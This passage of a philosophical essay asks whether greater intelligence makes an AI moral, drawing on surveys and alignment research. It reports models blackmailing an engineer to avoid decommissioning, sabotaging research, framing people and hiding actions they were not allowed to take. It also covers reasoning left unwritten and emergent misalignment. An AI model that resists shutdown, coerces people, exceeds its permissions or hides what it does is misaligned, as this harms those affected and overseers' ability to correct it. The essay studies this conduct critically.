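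The argument may also not apply to systems trained in other ways. In supervised learning, a system learns to reproduce examples, such as the next word in a text. The final goal of such a system is harder to identify, and Dung mentions a claim that purely supervised systems can't have goals at all. Commercial language models are an intermediate case because they first learn to predict an enormous amount of human writing, including moral argument, and developers then use reinforcement learning to shape how they respond.

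A more ambitious argument is that morality emerges in any agent that pursues a goal, because the agent must rank its options. But an agent can rank its options by any final goal. A paperclip maximiser might have to decide whether to risk all its existing paperclips for a chance of making many more. If it adopts a rule against destroying paperclips, someone could call this a simple morality. The rule still exists only for the sake of paperclips, so calling it moral doesn't make the maximiser any safer for people.

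The argument is stronger for a machine with many competing goals, which might have to weigh a great deal before doing anything drastic. If each extra goal doubled the work of finding the best plan, a machine with a thousand goals would need about 10^301 operations, far more than any computer could perform. But a machine can act without finding the best plan, just as people start wars even though they have many goals and can't calculate how to satisfy them all.

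### What people expect of an intelligent machine

The idea that a superintelligence would be moral may appeal to people partly because of how they judge one another. In *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* (2026), Myers and Everett ran nine pre-registered studies, with about 3,900 participants in total, to test whether people infer a machine's morality from its intelligence. In the five main studies, UK participants read about an AI called OmegaAI or a man called Tom.

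In one study, 695 people were told that experts had rated an agent as either extremely high or very low in intelligence or in morality. They expected the more intelligent agents to be more moral, whether human or artificial. In another study, 739 people were told that a scientific breakthrough had made an unintelligent agent superhumanly intelligent. They then rated the agent as more moral, and the increase was larger for the AI than for the human.

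These results could mean only that people expect an intelligent machine to *understand* morality better, which would be reasonable. Myers and Everett therefore defined intelligence for later participants as the ability to achieve one's goals, whatever they are. They then asked separately about moral competence (knowing moral norms, predicting good and bad outcomes, and justifying actions) and moral motivation (avoiding harm, helping others, and being fair).

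| Study | Participants | What they read | Effect on expected moral competence | Effect on expected moral motivation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2a | 353 | Agent has high or low intelligence | Explains 50% of remaining variance | Explains 16% of remaining variance |
| 2b | 362 | Agent's intelligence rises sharply | Large rise, similar for both agents | Rise of 1.07 standard deviations for the AI, 0.56 for Tom |
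| 3 | 365 | Same, but participants rate the change directly | Expected rise for both (effect size 1.25) | Expected rise for both (0.92 for the AI, 0.89 for Tom) |

Participants therefore expected a machine that was better at achieving its goals to care more about others, even though the definition of intelligence mentioned no particular goals. Expected moral motivation also predicted trust. In study 2b, greater intelligence made participants trust the AI much more but didn't significantly change their trust in Tom. In study 3, however, participants expected greater intelligence to make both agents more dangerous as well as more trustworthy.

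The result for motivation is probably less clear than it looks. The fairness question was partly about being unbiased and impartial, which may sound like a skill. In studies 2b and 3, the agent began with very low intelligence, so participants may have doubted that it could be motivated to help anyone. Some of the increase could then reflect the belief, which Bostrom shares, that a machine needs a certain amount of intelligence to have any motives.

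These experiments measure what people believe about the motivational claim, not whether it is true. They still give us a reason to be careful with the intuition that such a clever AI would see that paperclips don't matter and stop making them, since people apparently have a similar intuition about any capable agent. The intuition might even be a fair guide to today's AI systems, since Myers and Everett cite evidence that more capable ones tend to agree better with human moral judgments. But they attribute this largely to deliberate safety training, so someone who credits intelligence instead will wrongly trust a capable system whose developer skipped that training.

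### Models that see the problem and go ahead

Language models allow a more direct comparison of moral judgment and conduct. In 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that models from across the industry sometimes did seriously harmful things in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing engineers to avoid being shut down. Anthropic calls this behaviour agentic misalignment. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) investigates its causes and how to prevent it.

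In one scenario, a model has the goal of serving American interests and has access to a company's emails. The emails show that an employee called Kyle is about to decommission the model and is having an affair. Models that chose blackmail often wrote out reasoning first. One called using the affair "an ethical gray area" that people could consider blackmail, but went ahead on the grounds that decommissioning would permanently end its ability to serve its purpose. Claude Sonnet 4 took the harmful option an average of 22 per cent of the time across three kinds of test, in which a model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

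This bears on the motivation step of the bridge premise. The model could identify the moral objection but went ahead anyway. However, it called the act a grey area rather than wrong, so the case doesn't clearly show an agent that knows what it ought to do and doesn't care. An internalist about moral judgment could also deny that the model made a sincere judgment. Luise Müller's *AI Agents and the Hard Problem of Moral Normativity* describes a similar gap in agents that pretend to share our values while secretly pursuing something else. She suggests that such agents may be morally competent, but that their competence is "fickle" when it comes to the authority of ethical standards.

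We also can't assume that a model's written reasoning shows what moved it. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports a growing concern that models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. A model might write that its mission is at stake when something else inside it produced the blackmail, so its stated reason may not be its motivating reason, if it has one.

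#### Were the models playing a part?

An email archive that reveals both the model's imminent shutdown and an affair it could exploit resembles the start of a thriller, so the model may have been continuing the story without any desire of its own to survive. Kutasov and colleagues largely accept this explanation. They think Claude's safety training consisted mostly of ordinary chat and didn't prepare it to act on its own with software tools, so in an unfamiliar situation it relied on what it had learned from the text it was first trained on, which includes many stories about AIs that turn on people. In a test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

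If this is right, the blackmail isn't good evidence that the model has a lasting goal of self-preservation. But it shows that a system can produce competent moral commentary while acting harmfully, and a system that plays a villain while it controls a real email account will send a real threat. Lindsey also mentions cases outside fiction, in which Claude and other AI systems used cyber exploits against real people and systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take.

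The role-playing explanation also complicates Dung's picture, in which a system has one goal fixed by its reward. A language model seems to have learned many characters, and its conduct depends on which one the situation brings out. *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by Betley and colleagues, suggests that traits within a character are connected. They trained models to write insecure code without warning the user, and some of the models then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. This effect largely disappeared when the training examples made clear that the user wanted insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a class. Railton would expect ethical traits to cluster, but the traits that clustered here were bad ones, and the result connects different kinds of conduct rather than good conduct and intelligence.

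### Training on reasons

To change Claude's behaviour, Kutasov and colleagues first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting temptations like those in the tests. This reduced the rate of harmful choices surprisingly little, from 22 to 15 per cent.

Next, they had a model write example responses under extra instructions, such as to be honest and respect legitimate rules, and removed those instructions before training on the responses. The AI in these examples was more likely to discuss its values and explain why it was refusing. Training on the best set reduced the rate to about 3 per cent, and training on nearly three times as much data reduced it to about 1 per cent.

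In the most striking experiment, the user faced the dilemma rather than the AI. The user could achieve a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight, and the AI gave thoughtful advice. Training on these "difficult advice" examples worked as well as the best earlier method with about one twenty-eighth as much text, and the resulting model also did better on a broader assessment of its behaviour. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Claude had revised each answer to fit its constitution, which Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues describe in *Claude's Constitution* (2026) as a detailed account of the values and behaviour Anthropic intends Claude to have. Without this revision, the rate of harmful choices was 19 per cent.

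These results are the best support here for a link between moral reasoning and moral conduct. The model was trained to explain what other people should do, and its own actions improved in a very different setting. Someone who thinks moral understanding never motivates action would not have predicted this.

But Anthropic chose the values, and the examples presented an AI that endorsed them, so the training didn't test what a model would come to value through greater intelligence alone. The model may have learned to be the kind of character who gives such advice, which would explain the result without supposing that it discovered any moral truth. In another experiment, training a model on documents about the constitution together with stories about AIs that behaved well had a similar effect. Its rate of blackmail fell from 65 to 19 per cent, though none of the stories was specifically about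 blackmail.

The experiments in *Teaching Claude Why* measured what the model did after reading explanations of why an action is right. Such explanations give considerations that favour the action, and those in the training examples may well be good ones. Kyle's privacy, for example, does seem to count against blackmailing him. But the results would have been the same if the explanations had been persuasive but mistaken, so they don't support the claim that the model's goals, old or new, provide it with normative reasons.

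#### How far the lessons spread

If ethical and intellectual sensitivity have a common underlying source, moral training should spread easily to new situations. The evidence on this is mixed. When Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained a smaller Claude model on constitutional documents, the benefits lasted through later reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that training a model on documents about misaligned AI made it behave worse in situations resembling those documents, but the effect tended to disappear after training in reasoning. On more realistic tests, whether the documents showed AIs behaving well or badly made no substantial difference. The two companies used different models and materials, and Kutasov and colleagues warn that their methods may depend on details of Anthropic's training.

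Even among Anthropic's models, good behaviour can be limited to situations like those in training. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas resembling the tests, and the model almost never blackmailed anyone when tested. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic trained with the broader methods and which scored zero on the original tests. Lindsey writes that alignment training frequently fails to carry over to new situations, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often affect its behaviour only in limited contexts.

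Kutasov and colleagues found another gap when they asked models about their values in two ways. A model could answer "what does Claude think" differently from "what do you think", and the difference persisted even in Opus 4.5. The researchers take this to mean that the model hasn't fully identified with the character Anthropic wants it to have. A person can similarly know the teachings of their church without believing them.

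All of this poses a problem for a strong version of Railton's hypothesis that removing a machine's ethical sensitivity would seriously impair its intelligence. According to Myers and Everett, highly capable models that never had safety training, or were retrained to remove its effects, don't show the same moral alignment. Railton could reply that these models learned mostly by reading about people, whereas he hopes that machines will "grow up socially", by working with people and depending on them. To test that, researchers would have to raise a machine this way, remove its concern for others, and see whether it became worse at solving problems.
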